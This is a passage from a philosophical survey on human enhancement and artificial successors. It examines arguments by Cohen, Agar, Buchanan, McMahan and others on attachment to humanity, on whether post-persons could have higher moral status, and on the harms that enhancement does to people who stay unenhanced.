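A post on the blog Philosophy, Etc. (2008), responding to an early draft, objected that attachment merely distorts people's preferences. People would not want to exchange their friends for strangers with whom they would have even better friendships, but the post treats this reluctance as a fortunate bias that is not strictly rational. It is hard to see what would be rational about the alternative, since a woman who was ready to exchange her friends whenever better ones became available would hardly have friends at all. This reply defends personal valuing better than particular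 valuing, because a person could fully admire the pyramid while thinking that a better one should replace it.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, reach a similar view with a story about Michelangelo. If he could carve a better statue only by destroying his *David*, people would want him to leave it alone. But if he had finished a statue minutes ago and wanted to reuse the stone for a better one, they would mind much less. Both statues exist and are valuable, so *David* seems harder to replace because of its long history with the people who have admired it.

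Cohen conceded that a large enough gain can outweigh the bias and make it right to replace the old thing, though people should still mourn it. He also held that justice always takes priority. A government that could house homeless families only by demolishing a handsome theatre should demolish it, and the people who loved the theatre would be right to be sad. Critics suspect that the attitude is only the status quo bias that the reversal test was designed to expose. The shabby table suggests otherwise, since the family can say why they want that table and would not care about an equally old one from next door.

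Pugh and colleagues argue that Cohen's bias supports some enhancements. Drugs that prevented ageing, for example, would preserve the memory, hearing and strength that people now lose. Cohen also accepted that a thing can change and remain what it is. All Souls, his Oxford college, could install electricity, but Pugh and colleagues think a glass tower in the middle of its main quad would be an affront. They conclude that the bias counts mainly against sudden and radical changes that break people's sense of continuity with the past.

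### Agar's species-relative values

Nicholas Agar defended moderate enhancement in 2004. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued against radical enhancement on the ground that the value of a way of life can depend on one's species. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011) reconstructs his reasoning but supplies the first premise itself.

1. Humans should promote or honour their own values.
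2. Experiences and ways of life that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement is likely to create beings who are not human.
4. Their experiences and ways of life may therefore have no value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

A comparison with chimpanzees makes the second premise believable. Jamie Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) observes that few humans take great joy in picking lice out of one another's hair. Agar sees no evidence that radically enhanced beings would care any more about human friendships or art than humans care about grooming for lice. His argument allows that the lives of these beings could be excellent by their own standards and still contain little that a human has reason to want.

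The third premise is less secure. Agar defines a species by its members' ability and desire to reproduce with one another, and Bronstein notes that this definition may become obsolete if most reproduction takes place in a dish. But Agar would not need the word "species" if he could show that enhancement would change what people value.

The main objection is that people could change their point of view. If life after enhancement is valuable to the enhanced, other people could become enhanced and value it too. Agar answers that species boundaries are more likely to matter morally than cultural ones, but that alone doesn't explain why nobody should cross a species boundary.

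A better answer is that people have to decide with the values they have now. Suppose a pill would make a pianist indifferent to music and delighted by sorting gravel. She would not regret taking it, but that gives her little reason to take it. But people often welcome changes in their values. A man who finds babies dull may want to become a father, knowing that he will soon care about his daughter more than anything else. He can want this because he already admires what he will come to love. Agar's argument is therefore strongest against changes whose results nobody can yet understand or admire.

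Even then, the pianist, like the deaf man who declines an operation, is entitled to refuse only for herself. To justify a general ban, Agar relies on a precautionary principle, which requires supporters of radical enhancement to show that they can avoid the terrible outcomes he describes. Such a principle needs to specify how bad an outcome must be, and how strong the evidence for it, before the principle applies. Philosophical Disquisitions criticises Agar for not having specified this in his opening chapters. Precaution can also favour enhancement. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argue that moral enhancement may become necessary because small groups will increasingly be able to destroy the human race.

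Agar's reply to the charge of speciesism is more widely useful. Bronstein reports that Agar distinguishes racism, which harms people who exist, from "mere existential prejudice", which concerns beings who do not exist yet. If a couple decide not to create an artificial mind because they would rather have a human child, they have treated nobody as an inferior. But the distinction no longer answers the charge once successors exist. Refusing to give an artificial person a job just because she isn't human would look much more like racism.

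### When the alternative is losing humanity

Pugh and colleagues concluded in 2016 that partiality for humanity might be defensible but gives only weak reasons against enhancement. They argued that it could at most set limits on enhancement, because duties to persons take priority and many enhancements preserve what people value about being human. However, they were considering changes that would leave humanity in existence and perhaps improve it, which supersession by artificial minds would not do.

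In their 2013 paper, Pugh and colleagues defend enhancement by contrasting two husbands. Charles takes a drug to reduce the envy that is ruining his marriage to Charlotte. Neither of them is being disloyal, because they want to improve the marriage they have. An adulterer who leaves his wife for someone more charming is disloyal, because he treats her as replaceable. Pugh and colleagues think enhancement resembles what Charles does. Their defence doesn't cover making artificial minds to take over from humans, because that resembles what the adulterer does.

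The reason to side with humanity is no stronger when the successor does not yet exist, but the reasons against may be weaker. In Case Two, the alien will die if the rescuer chooses the human. A successor that nobody has made needs no rescue, and people who decline to make it break no duty to an existing person, so even a weak reason might settle the matter. The stronger opposing claims come from existing humans who need what successors could provide. A patient whose cancer only a superhuman researcher could cure has a far more serious claim than someone who wants humanity to keep its place. Partiality could still favour a slower route to the cure that did not put humanity's future at risk, provided the patient could wait.

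How much partiality counts also depends on what humans would lose. In *Surpassed*, they lose first place but keep their families, their languages and their history. The Great Pyramid was the tallest building in the world for more than three thousand years, and it was no less worth preserving once a taller one was built. Someone attached to humanity can feel the same way about being surpassed. Their objection is stronger if the change undermines activities they love, for instance if people stop training as mathematicians because machines prove everything first.

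Williams and Cohen offer the most help with *Childless Succession*, because humanity itself disappears in that case and nobody violates anyone's rights. Cohen's bias protects things that exist. It can apply here, even though the people who exist die of old age as they would have done anyway, because humanity also exists and can outlast its members. All Souls, likewise, has outlived every fellow it elected in its first five centuries. If the fellows elected nobody new and left the buildings to a better institute, something valuable would end even though no fellow was worse off.

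It doesn't follow that any couple owes humanity a child. A woman who doesn't want children has a far stronger claim over her own body and life than strangers have to the survival of their kind. The objection is better directed at a company or government that set out to replace human children with artificial heirs. Suppose a grandfather leaves a table to five cousins jointly, and four want to burn it and buy a new one. The fifth cannot expect to win every such argument, but the others owe her an answer because the table is hers too. Nobody owns humanity in that way, but if people can share a history worth valuing, those who want it to continue have a similar claim to an answer from those deliberately ending it.

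Partiality toward humans adds little in the other two cases. The victims of *Conquest* can object as persons, whatever their species. In *Divided Humanity*, the enhanced were born into the same history as everyone else, so attachment to humanity gives us as much reason to care about them as about the unenhanced, unless enhancement has changed them so much that the relationship no longer means anything to either side.

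Humans also have a selfish reason to prefer the weak version of partiality. If humans are entitled to favor their own kind, successors are presumably entitled to favor theirs, and they would have more power to do so. Successors who thought only a slight preference was justified would still have to rescue a human from a fire, whereas successors who always put their own kind first would leave humans in the position of the animals that humans now eat.

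## 2009 to 2013: whether successors could have higher moral status

If each side could appeal only to partiality, humans and successors would be in the same position in principle, since each could favour its own kind. Humans would have a weaker case if even an impartial judge had to side with the successors. Most people think a human counts for more than a horse, and not only to other humans. Butler predicted that humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. If he was right about moral status as well as power, successors might be entitled to use humans in ways that no human may use another.

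Between 2009 and 2013, philosophers debated whether any being could have a higher moral status than a person. They called such beings post-persons or supra-persons. Most of these philosophers had radically enhanced humans in mind, but their arguments depend little on how a successor came to exist.

### Buchanan's threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan set the terms of the debate in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). His central claim, the "moral equality assumption", is that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. For Buchanan, the main characteristic is the capacity for practical reason, or for giving other people reasons and holding them to account. How well someone uses this capacity doesn't affect their status. A judge may be far better at weighing reasons than the burglar she is sentencing, but both have the same right not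 to be killed for their organs.

On this view, improving a person's practical reason would produce a better reasoner, not a being of a higher kind. Buchanan thought the capacity mattered in this all-or-nothing way because of what changes once a being can respond to reasons. Others must then reason with it instead of manipulating it, they need a special justification for coercing it, and they can hold it responsible for what it does. He found it hard to see what comparably important change would follow if the same being became much better at responding to reasons. He admitted that this might be a failure of imagination, but he didn't find the idea of a higher status convincing unless someone could describe the threshold for it. He worried more that enhanced people might shut others out of political life despite being their moral equals.

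*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray, 2020) summarises the philosopher Stan Husi's objection to the threshold. If x is just enough practical reason to make someone a person, taking away a small amount, n, makes an enormous difference to their status, because x − n is below the threshold. But adding n, or even a thousand times n, makes no difference. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to take seriously.

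But such an asymmetry isn't odd when what matters is whether something is enough for a purpose. A rope that is too short can't save a drowning man, but once it reaches him, extra length makes no difference. Husi therefore needs a reason to think that status depends on how much practical reason someone has, rather than on whether they have enough to take part in giving and answering reasons.

### Thresholds and scales

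In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar (2013) uses a classification by the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas to distinguish at least three ways in which moral status could depend on ability.

- On a continuous scale, any increase in ability raises a being's status, just as any extra money makes a person wealthier.
- With a strong threshold, no increase beyond the threshold makes a difference, however large it is.
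- With a weak threshold, moderate increases beyond the threshold make no difference, but a large enough increase might.

Agar illustrates weak thresholds with a language school that tests students of Spanish and puts them in an introductory, intermediate or advanced class. Students who barely qualified for the intermediate class get the same lessons as those who just missed the advanced one, but any of them could move up by learning enough Spanish. In the same way, all humans with practical reason, from the least able to the most able, might share one moral status, and radically enhanced people might have a higher one.

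Buchanan needs a strong threshold, but the equality of human persons can't establish one, because every human anyone has met falls within the range where strong and weak thresholds have the same implications. Human equality does count against a continuous scale of moral status, on which a professor would have a slightly stronger right to life than a less intelligent porter. Judgements about animals also count against such a scale. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) mentions genetically modified mice with better memories and lives up to 65 per cent longer, and few people would say that such a mouse has higher moral status than its unmodified cage-mates.

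The language school analogy shows only that a second threshold is possible. A school has a practical reason to divide its students, since a teacher cannot teach beginners and advanced students together. Someone who thinks there is a moral class above persons needs to explain what that division would be for.

### Inviolability in degrees

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) replies to the objection that no being could have a higher status than persons because persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them for the good of others. He argues that few people believe this protection is absolute, so another being could have more of it. Most people would allow someone to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to prevent the murder of a very large number of others.

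McMahan also thinks that absolute prohibitions are arbitrary. The mildest act that counts as torture is only slightly worse for the victim than some other act that doesn't count. Someone who thinks torture is absolutely wrong must forbid the first act even if it would prevent a catastrophe, but can allow the second for the same purpose. Whether thousands of people live then depends on a trivial difference to the victim. If McMahan is right, protection against sacrifice comes in degrees, and some possible being could have more of it than persons do.

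McMahan imagines supra-persons whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and whose lives are also richer and longer. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only if it saves about 1,000 others. He thinks it might then be permissible to kill an ordinary person to save only 950 supra-persons, or 900. But killing a supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

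An example with invented numbers and a bigger gap makes the implications easier to see. Suppose it is permissible to sacrifice a person only to save at least 1,000 people, and a post-person only to save at least 10,000. A dam is about to burst and drown 5,000 people, and the engineers can prevent this only by flooding a tunnel in which someone is trapped. They may flood the tunnel if a person is trapped there, but must let the 5,000 drown if it is a post-person. If there are two tunnels, one with a person in it and one with a post-person, and flooding either would work, they must flood the one with the person. With only 500 lives at stake, they may not flood either tunnel.

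The person alone in the tunnel has not lost any protection, since the engineers could have sacrificed him to save 5,000 people even if post-persons had never existed. He would be worse off only if the engineers had to choose between him and a post-person, or if saving a small number of post-persons could also justify his death. If each post-person counted for ten people in that calculation too, saving 100 of them would be enough. But the example's numbers don't imply that they would count this way, because a being could be very hard to justify sacrificing without being entitled to have others sacrificed for it.

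McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that simply having more of our present capacities would not raise a being's status, but entirely new capacities might. Self-consciousness, for example, seems to have emerged from improvements in several capacities that other animals also have. McMahan suggests that supra-persons might have a strong kind of free will that many philosophers think humans lack, or might experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view.

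Neither suggestion is very persuasive. Philosophers who deny that humans have the strong kind of free will often draw conclusions about blame and punishment, but they don't usually conclude that murder is less serious than people thought. Feeling other people's pain might make a supra-person unusually kind, but a kind paramedic doesn't have a stronger right to life than a callous one. McMahan concedes that his speculations prove nothing, but adds that a single threshold with all humans above it and all animals below it seems "too congenial to be true". That is a reason to examine the belief in such a threshold carefully, but people who benefit from a principle can still be right about it, as poor men were when they demanded the vote.

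McMahan's main subject is humans with the most severe cognitive disabilities, whose abilities are no greater than those of some animals. Most people think it would be wrong to kill such a human for organs that would save several others, but would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee to save one person. If being far less able than other humans does not lower the moral status of these disabled humans, it is unclear why being far less able than successors should give everyone else a lower status than those successors. Buchanan's threshold gives most humans a more direct defence, but anyone who relies on it needs another ground for protecting humans who lack practical reason.

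### Agar's argument

Agar's earlier case against radical enhancement was about what humans have reason to value, but his argument about moral status would apply even if the lives of enhanced beings were wonderful by human standards.

1. There are at least three moral statuses: the zero status of rocks, the status of sentient animals such as sheep, and the status of persons.
2. The abilities that make up practical reason can improve without limit, so there is probably a fourth status somewhere above personhood.
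3. Humans cannot describe what would give a being this status, but minds wiser than ours would probably recognise it, and humans should defer to them.
4. In "supreme emergencies", when a sacrifice is necessary to prevent a great many deaths, ordinary persons would be better candidates for sacrifice than post-persons.
5. Post-persons could also sacrifice ordinary persons in "supreme opportunities", when this would bring post-persons large benefits, much as humans experiment on monkeys.
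6. Ordinary persons would probably not receive enough in return to make up for this.
7. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so people should not take the risk.

Agar assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power and would treat humans exactly as they deserved, which makes his conclusion more disturbing. If post-persons selected a woman for a lethal experiment, she could not complain about their decision, because it would be morally correct. She could complain only about the people who had created beings with such strong claims. Agar compares her to people left without food in an orderly future where climate change has made it scarce and officials distribute it justly. The people who go without should direct their complaint at those who caused the scarcity, not at the officials.

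He does not claim to be certain of any of this. As with climate change, he thinks a moderate probability of something so bad is enough to make it wrong not to try to prevent it.

### Whether there is a fourth status

Agar compares his induction to the search for intelligent life on other planets. Scientists have only one example of a planet with intelligent life, whereas he has three examples of moral status. He also points out that only some abilities have a natural maximum. A speaker could in principle know everything about English, but there will always be more mathematics to learn, and he thinks practical reason resembles mathematics.

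But a scale can continue without producing another status. In England, the police cannot charge a child under ten with a crime, those from ten to seventeen normally go to youth courts, and adults go to ordinary courts. The law draws these lines according to how responsible people are for what they do. It has no fourth group for people over fifty because they are not responsible in any further way than younger adults are.

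Moral statuses may also have different explanations that don't form a series. A cat counts for more than a rock because it can suffer. A person seems to count for more than a cat because a person can make and answer claims. Neither fact shows whether some further ability would matter in a new way. In a related reply to Agar, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller says he thinks talk of moral status is mostly a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that strike people as morally relevant. Rocks have zero status because they can't feel or think, so nobody can hurt or kill them. If that is right, the number of statuses so far is not independent evidence for another one, and someone arguing for a higher status would have to name a capacity and explain why it mattered.

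Agar answers that humans should not expect to be able to name the reasoning that makes a being a post-person. Someone who really understands the proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in logic, could write out its main steps. Similarly, he argues, anyone who really understood the reasoning of a post-person could do it, and so would already be a post-person.

People can understand what an ability is, and why it matters, without having it. Someone who cannot swim can still understand why lifeguards must be able to. Two other philosophers in the debate were able to describe post-persons. Sparrow (2012) suggested in *The Perils of Post-Persons* that beings who were telepathic, or who lived for hundreds of centuries, would have interests that humans lack. David DeGrazia imagined a population in 2145 whose members learn ten or twelve languages, remember their childhoods in detail and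 are impartial whenever morality requires it. They reach correct moral judgements as reliably under stress as at leisure, and they treat weakness of will as a psychological disorder.

The post-persons DeGrazia imagines regard humans as haphazard moral agents. He thinks they have about as much justification for believing that they have higher moral status as humans have for ranking themselves above animals, though he does not conclude that the belief is true. A defender of Buchanan will say that humans, unlike animals, can be accountable. DeGrazia replies that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite friends of the family. Perhaps post-persons can dismiss human accountability if humans can dismiss the dog's small degree of it.

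However, the dog differs from a human in more than degree. Its owner can teach it not to bite the postman, but he can't explain why, and the dog can't reply that the rule is unfair. Even a very unreliable human can understand reasons and dispute them. A gambler who keeps breaking his promises to his wife may understand what he promised, admit that she is right to be angry and object if she accuses him of something he didn't do. Post-persons could still reason with him, even if they trusted him with very little.

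DeGrazia tentatively prefers to give up levels of moral status. On what he calls the interests model, all sentient beings have the same status, but some have more at stake. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four, the people may throw the dog overboard because it would lose less by dying. On this model, humans would not have a lower status than post-persons, but Douglas pointed out that beings with stronger interests might still have stronger claims.

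The third step of Agar's argument also appeals to deference. He still finds it absurd that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. He recommends deferring in the same way to sincere beings who reason about morality much better than humans can. The bioethicist David Wasserman objected that this is an extreme view even for someone who believes in moral truths. Michael Smith, the philosopher on whom Agar relies, claims only that people have gradually come to agree about matters such as slavery, democracy and the rights of women. Those examples give little support to Agar's prediction, because in each case people concluded that there were fewer differences of rank than they had thought.

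Mathematicians also have nothing to gain from persuading Agar that 0.999… equals 1, whereas post-persons would have a great deal to gain from persuading humans that post-persons are superior. Sincerity would not remove this worry, because many slave owners sincerely believed that they were superior to the people they owned. No human has met a post-person, so for now deferring to wiser minds means deferring to a guess about what they would say. Agar bases that guess on the same three statuses as his induction, so the appeal to deference doesn't strengthen the induction if it is weak.

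### Monkeys and experiments

The fifth step would affect humans most, because opportunities for benefit arise much more often than supreme emergencies. Doctors may not conduct lethal experiments on one person to help others, even if the knowledge would be extremely valuable. Agar considers two explanations for this prohibition. If a person's practical reason rules out such experiments, humans would keep this protection after post-persons arrived. If the prohibition instead holds because nobody else involved has a higher status, humans would lose the protection whenever a post-person stood to benefit.

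Agar prefers the second explanation because people accept that beings with lower moral status may be used to benefit those with higher status. They feed carrots to rabbits, and they conduct painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Monkeys are useful in these experiments because they are related to humans. If post-persons descended from humans, they might find humans useful for the same reason.

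But these examples support the first explanation just as well. A carrot has no interests, and a farmer who leaves it to rot in the ground doesn't wrong it, so the rabbit's higher status does not explain why it may have the carrot. Both explanations imply that monkeys have less protection than humans, because monkeys seem to lack practical reason and also rank below the humans who benefit. To find out which explanation is correct, we would need a being that has practical reason but ranks below someone else, and there has never been an uncontroversial example.

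Suppose a post-person with a fatal disease arrives at a hospital, and his doctors could develop a cure by killing one of the nurses. The day before, everyone agreed that it would be wrong to kill her for research, and nothing about her has changed since. She can still refuse, ask the post-person to justify what he proposes, and tell him why his answer doesn't satisfy her. She could also offer to give blood every week if he agrees to leave her alone, and both could keep the agreement.

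A laboratory monkey's screams and struggles matter because they show that it is suffering or afraid, but it cannot propose terms to the researchers or promise to cooperate in a less painful experiment. Humans can understand reasons, make claims on others and keep agreements, so post-persons would have an alternative to force that researchers don't have with monkeys. This difference is significant even if post-persons found human arguments slow and childish.

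Sparrow doubts that post-persons would see it this way. Humans judge what counts as reasoning by the standards of human life. Beings who lived for 100,000 years might think of humans as gadflies that could not concentrate long enough to reason properly. He compares humans in this position to children, who can give reasons to some extent but whom adults don't treat as fully accountable. But adults respond to children's limitations by protecting them and making decisions for them, not by experimenting on them. If humans were like children to post-persons, humans might have reason to complain about paternalism, but the comparison would not justify killing them.

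The inference from monkeys also depends on whether humans treat monkeys rightly. Agar supports his sixth step by pointing out that a monkey whose suffering helped to produce a treatment for Parkinson's disease would not get the treatment until every human patient had received it. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, replies that this example sets aside Agar's own assumption that post-persons never mistreat anyone, since humans often mistreat animals. Existing monkeys may well be worse off because humans exist, but the proper comparison is with a world where humans treat monkeys only in ways that morality allows. Nobody knows whether the existence of humans would make monkeys worse off in that world. The answer depends partly on how much compensation morality requires for permissible harms.

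McMahan believes that much of our treatment of animals is indefensible. People in the United States kill billions of animals a year, mostly after long periods of suffering, for what he considers a trivial difference in pleasure between meals with and without meat. If he is right, this common practice is poor evidence of what beings with higher status may do, and post-persons could not justify mistreating us by citing it.

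Our treatment of animals is better evidence of how successors might behave, which Sparrow thinks matters more than whether their behavior would be justified. Humans abuse animals on an enormous scale, including apes that have as good a claim to be persons as many humans do. He suggests that people may even mark their own higher status partly by what they allow themselves to do to those below them. Successors might behave better than humans, but there is no guarantee. If they did not, humans would have a straightforward complaint about harm, whether or not a fourth status exists.

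### Complaining to the makers

Even if Agar is right about post-persons' claims, human complaints about the creation of post-persons may seem odd. Buchanan pointed out that something can be bad for people without wronging them. If the arrival of post-persons left humans worse off, perhaps humans would have lost only privileges that they don't deserve even now.

Agar could reply with an example. A couple spend all the money they can spare on treatment for their seriously ill son. They decide to have another baby. Once she is born, they have to feed and clothe her, so they can no longer afford the best treatment for her brother. The boy has no complaint against his sister, and his parents may be right to divide their money as they do, but he can reasonably ask why they decided to have her. He had a good claim to the treatment before she was born, and her competing needs don't show that he never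 had one.

The boy's parents may have a satisfactory answer, and so may people who create post-persons. Douglas distinguishes two possible answers. One is that the harm is compensated, meaning that the people who suffer it also receive benefits that leave them no worse off overall. Post-persons might compensate humans by curing diseases or making everyone rich. The other is that the harm is outweighed, meaning that those people remain worse off but something else justifies it. For example, post-persons might live such fulfilling lives that it was right to create them even if humans were worse off.

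Douglas supports the second possibility with a thought experiment in which the world contains all the animals that exist now, but no persons. A godlike observer has to decide whether to create persons, many of whom will have rich and fulfilling lives, although they will make the other animals' lives worse. Douglas doesn't think it would be clearly wrong to create them.

He may be right, but we are not neutral judges of this example, because it concerns our own creation. The animals also could not have understood the observer's choice or objected to it. If humans did object to the creation of post-persons, it would be harder to justify to them, especially if some of them would later die in experiments. A fertility clinic may not take a kidney from an unwilling stranger so that a patient can have a baby, however happy the baby would be.

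Douglas's other suggestion is more promising. Existing people might become post-persons themselves and so gain greater protection against sacrifice, and this benefit might be open to everyone. But on Agar's assumptions, each person who became a post-person would make the remaining ordinary persons less secure. Someone who wanted to stay as she was might have to become a post-person to be safe, much like the humans in Moravec's forecast who had to leave their biology behind or risk being eaten.

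*Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (Persson, 2013) accepts that post-persons are possible but accuses Agar of counting only the interests of ordinary persons. Persson argues that if creating post-persons imposes heavy burdens on ordinary persons, it is bad overall only if the benefits to post-persons don't outweigh those burdens. Persson also challenged Agar's case against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End*, and Agar responded to that challenge in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own* (2013).

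Persson is right that Agar can't infer that something is bad overall just because it is bad for humans. But humans don't need that conclusion to object legitimately. The ill son's complaint was sound even if the world is better with his sister in it. Persson and Douglas raise the question of how much weight the complaint has, which depends partly on whether there is a strong reason to create beings who would never miss anything if nobody created them.

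Agar thinks there is no such reason, and he describes post-persons as especially needy beings whose needs we can avoid by not creating them. Wasserman questioned whether it is wrong to create someone because meeting their needs will burden others. A couple who expect their child to need expensive medical care don't seem to wrong the health service's other patients, even though the child will compete with them for treatment. But those patients only have to wait somewhat longer, and nobody will be entitled to kill them for the child's benefit. Agar's complaint is serious only because he expects post-persons to be entitled to so much, and he bases that expectation on the doubtful comparison with monkeys.

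### Later arguments

Philosophers continued to disagree about the moral status of successors. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, argues that people who base moral status on respect for persons must rank post-persons above humans. In one version of the argument, full moral status is the highest possible and belongs to beings with sophisticated mental capacities. Once post-persons exist, human capacities would be rudimentary by comparison, so humans would have only partial status.

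This treats "sophisticated" as a comparative term, like "tall". If basketball players move into a village, a man who was the tallest there may no longer seem tall, but he can still reach the top shelf. Likewise, if humans have full status because they can respond to reasons, meeting someone who does it better would not take that ability away. Terrill also defines post-persons as beings with a higher status, so his argument can't show that any radically enhanced person would be one. He sensibly concludes, though, that people who worry about ending up in a lower class have a reason to strengthen the protections that such classes have now.

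Contrary to the usual ranking, Gray thinks unenhanced humans would have a higher moral status than their radically enhanced successors. He thinks moral status should depend on vulnerability, and he expects enhanced people to be less vulnerable because they would control their own mental states, perhaps through implants that stimulate particular brain cells. They could then switch off pain, fear and boredom.

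In one of Gray's examples, a patient needs an organ, and each of two hospitals has a volunteer. Surgeons at the first use anaesthetics, but those at the second don't believe in them. It would be better to take the organ from the volunteer at the first hospital, who will suffer less. Gray thinks enhanced people resemble that volunteer because they could block their own pain. He also argues that they should be last to board the lifeboats of a sinking ship, since they would not feel the cold or be afraid of drowning. He adds that their greater abilities would have let them experience more of life than unenhanced people of the same age.

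Gray shows that successors' strengths could sometimes count against them, but his examples don't concern moral status. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and it is just as wrong to murder them as anyone else. A successor who drowned without fear would still die, and one who could have lived for a thousand years would lose more time than a human would. An artificial mind with a recent copy of itself on shore, however, would lose very little by going down with the ship. The human should have its seat in the lifeboat for that reason, not because humans have higher moral status.

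Artificial minds raise a further problem for Agar's initial ranking. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, concludes that current artificial systems are most likely not conscious in the human sense, though some theories of consciousness leave room for the possibility. An artificial mind might reason better than any human but feel nothing. It would then rank above humans in one respect that seems to matter and level with rocks in another. Agar's three statuses fall into a simple order partly because every reasoning being he considers can also suffer.

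*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that sentience and rationality support different kinds of moral claim. If an AI system could suffer, others would have to take its interests into account, as they should with animals, but they would not have to treat it as an equal. Chimpanzees, for example, are not denied the vote on the grounds that they are less sentient than humans. On this account, equality depends on being reasonable and rational, the capacities that the political philosopher John Rawls associated with persons. If a system with those capacities also had to be sentient to be a person, it would have no more moral standing than a chair until its first faint feeling, which would make it everyone's equal. *Artificial Persons* argues that such a small change is unlikely to make so much difference.

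If *Artificial Persons* is right about what makes beings equals, artificial successors could become humans' equals but not their superiors. An AI that was a thousand times better at reasoning would still owe others a justification, just as they would owe it one. Some people, though, will find it hard to believe that a mind without feelings could have any complaint.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might itself hold, while noting that there is no empirical evidence for them. Van Belle has high confidence in a "gradualist" principle, on which the superintelligence would give fewer rights and resources to less sentient species. Van Belle has low confidence that it would feel any special duty to humans for having created it, which counts against Moravec's hope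 that machines will treat us as their parents.

Van Belle is also confident in a more reassuring principle, that a superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that its own, still more powerful successors would treat it the same way. This would give it a reason to be kind even if it thought humans had a lower status. But the reason would apply only if the superintelligence expected to be surpassed and its successors were likely to follow its example.

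## 2010 to 2015: what enhancement does to people who remain unenhanced

Unenhanced humans could keep their full moral status and still end up worse off because other people had enhanced themselves. That alone would not show that anyone had wronged them. The same is true of Mill's disappointed examination candidates and of a baker who loses customers to a better baker.

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, lists five ways in which one person's enhancement could harm others.

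- *Deliberate harmful use.* People who set out to harm others may become better at it. The US Air Force has approved modafinil, a drug that helps tired people stay alert, and an alert pilot can kill more of the enemy.
- *Competitive disadvantage.* An athlete who takes a performance-enhancing drug makes it harder for her rivals to win.
- *Pressure or compulsion.* Other people may have to enhance themselves to keep up, or a government may order them to.
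- *Weaker aversion to harming.* A ruthless businessman might take something to suppress his altruism. Soldiers who could forget atrocities might commit them again and again without suffering for it.
- *Greater liability to permissible harm.* Enhancement might widen the range of cases in which others may harm the unenhanced, for instance if it gave the enhanced a higher moral status.

Only some of these harms wrong anybody. If the pilot is fighting an unjust war, the people he bombs have a complaint, mainly against him and his commanders. The drug's maker is in the same position as Mill's seller of poisons. But if the pilot is defending a city, the attackers have little ground to complain that the drug keeps him awake.

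The businessman's customers can object when he cheats them, whatever he has taken. They can also object to his taking it, because he has deliberately removed something that protected them. Other motorists can object to a man who drinks before he drives for the same reason.

### Competition for a fixed number of posts

Douglas doubts that people have reason to avoid every competitive harm. In his example, Jane cannot afford the latest textbook, which all her classmates have, but she could take a drug that improves her thinking and that none of them uses. This would make her classmates less competitive, but only by cancelling an advantage that was probably unfair. They may regret losing that advantage and still have no grounds for complaint.

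In *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, Greely and colleagues (2008) describe a contrary case, an examination that only a certain percentage of candidates can pass. Letting some candidates use enhancing drugs would be like letting some use a calculator in a maths test. Those who lose out can object not only that others beat them, but that they had a claim to take the test on the same terms as everyone else.

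This example uses invented numbers to help separate relative advantage from real gains. Suppose 120 equally able applicants want 20 research posts. The employer hires the most able applicants and draws lots when they are equal. An unenhanced researcher produces ten useful results a year, and an enhanced one produces twelve.

| | Chance if enhanced | Chance if unenhanced | Results per year from the 20 posts |
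| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is enhanced | – | 1 in 6 | 200 |
| 20 applicants are enhanced | certain | none | 240 |
| All 120 are enhanced | 1 in 6 | – | 240 |

The average chance is one in six in every row, because there are always 20 posts for 120 people. When 20 applicants take the drug, they gain at the expense of the other 100. Once the other 100 also take it, all 120 people are taking a drug and each has the same chance as at the start.

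Output does rise, by a fifth, and anyone who uses the results benefits, whoever gets the posts. Greely and colleagues similarly say that cognitive enhancement, unlike doping in sport, is often not zero-sum. But in the illustration the whole rise comes from the first 20 enhancements. The next 100 restore the odds and add nothing to the output of these posts, though they might make the unsuccessful applicants better at other jobs. So productivity can be a good reason for enhancing some people without being a reason for enhancing everyone. The other 100 applicants can admit that the extra results are valuable and still ask why they should have to take a drug to recover the chance they had before.

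### How one person's choice narrows another's

Each applicant in the illustration has a reason to take the drug whatever the others do, even though nobody forces her to. If nobody else does, the drug raises her chance of success from one in six to certainty. If everybody else does, it raises her chance from zero to one in six. In every case in between, the gain is at least one in six. Anyone who would accept the side effects for a gain of that size will therefore take the drug, and all 120 applicants might do so even though each would have preferred a contest without it.

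Fukuyama had asked whether anyone could hold back if some people moved ahead. Douglas says that such pressure might count as a soft form of coercion. Unlike ordinary coercion, it involves no threat. A mugger threatens his victim to get her money, but the first 20 applicants don't want the others to take the drug, and would do better if the others refused. How serious the pressure is depends on what happens to people who resist it. An applicant who refuses the drug and can find other decent work has suffered a disappointment, but if every job that pays the rent requires the drug, her freedom to refuse has lost most of its value.

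The spread of cars had a similar effect. Nobody had to buy one, but in many towns the shops moved to the ring road and the bus stopped running, so people who had been happy to walk could no longer buy food without driving. No single motorist had wronged them, but they could still complain to the council, which had planned the town as though everyone drove.

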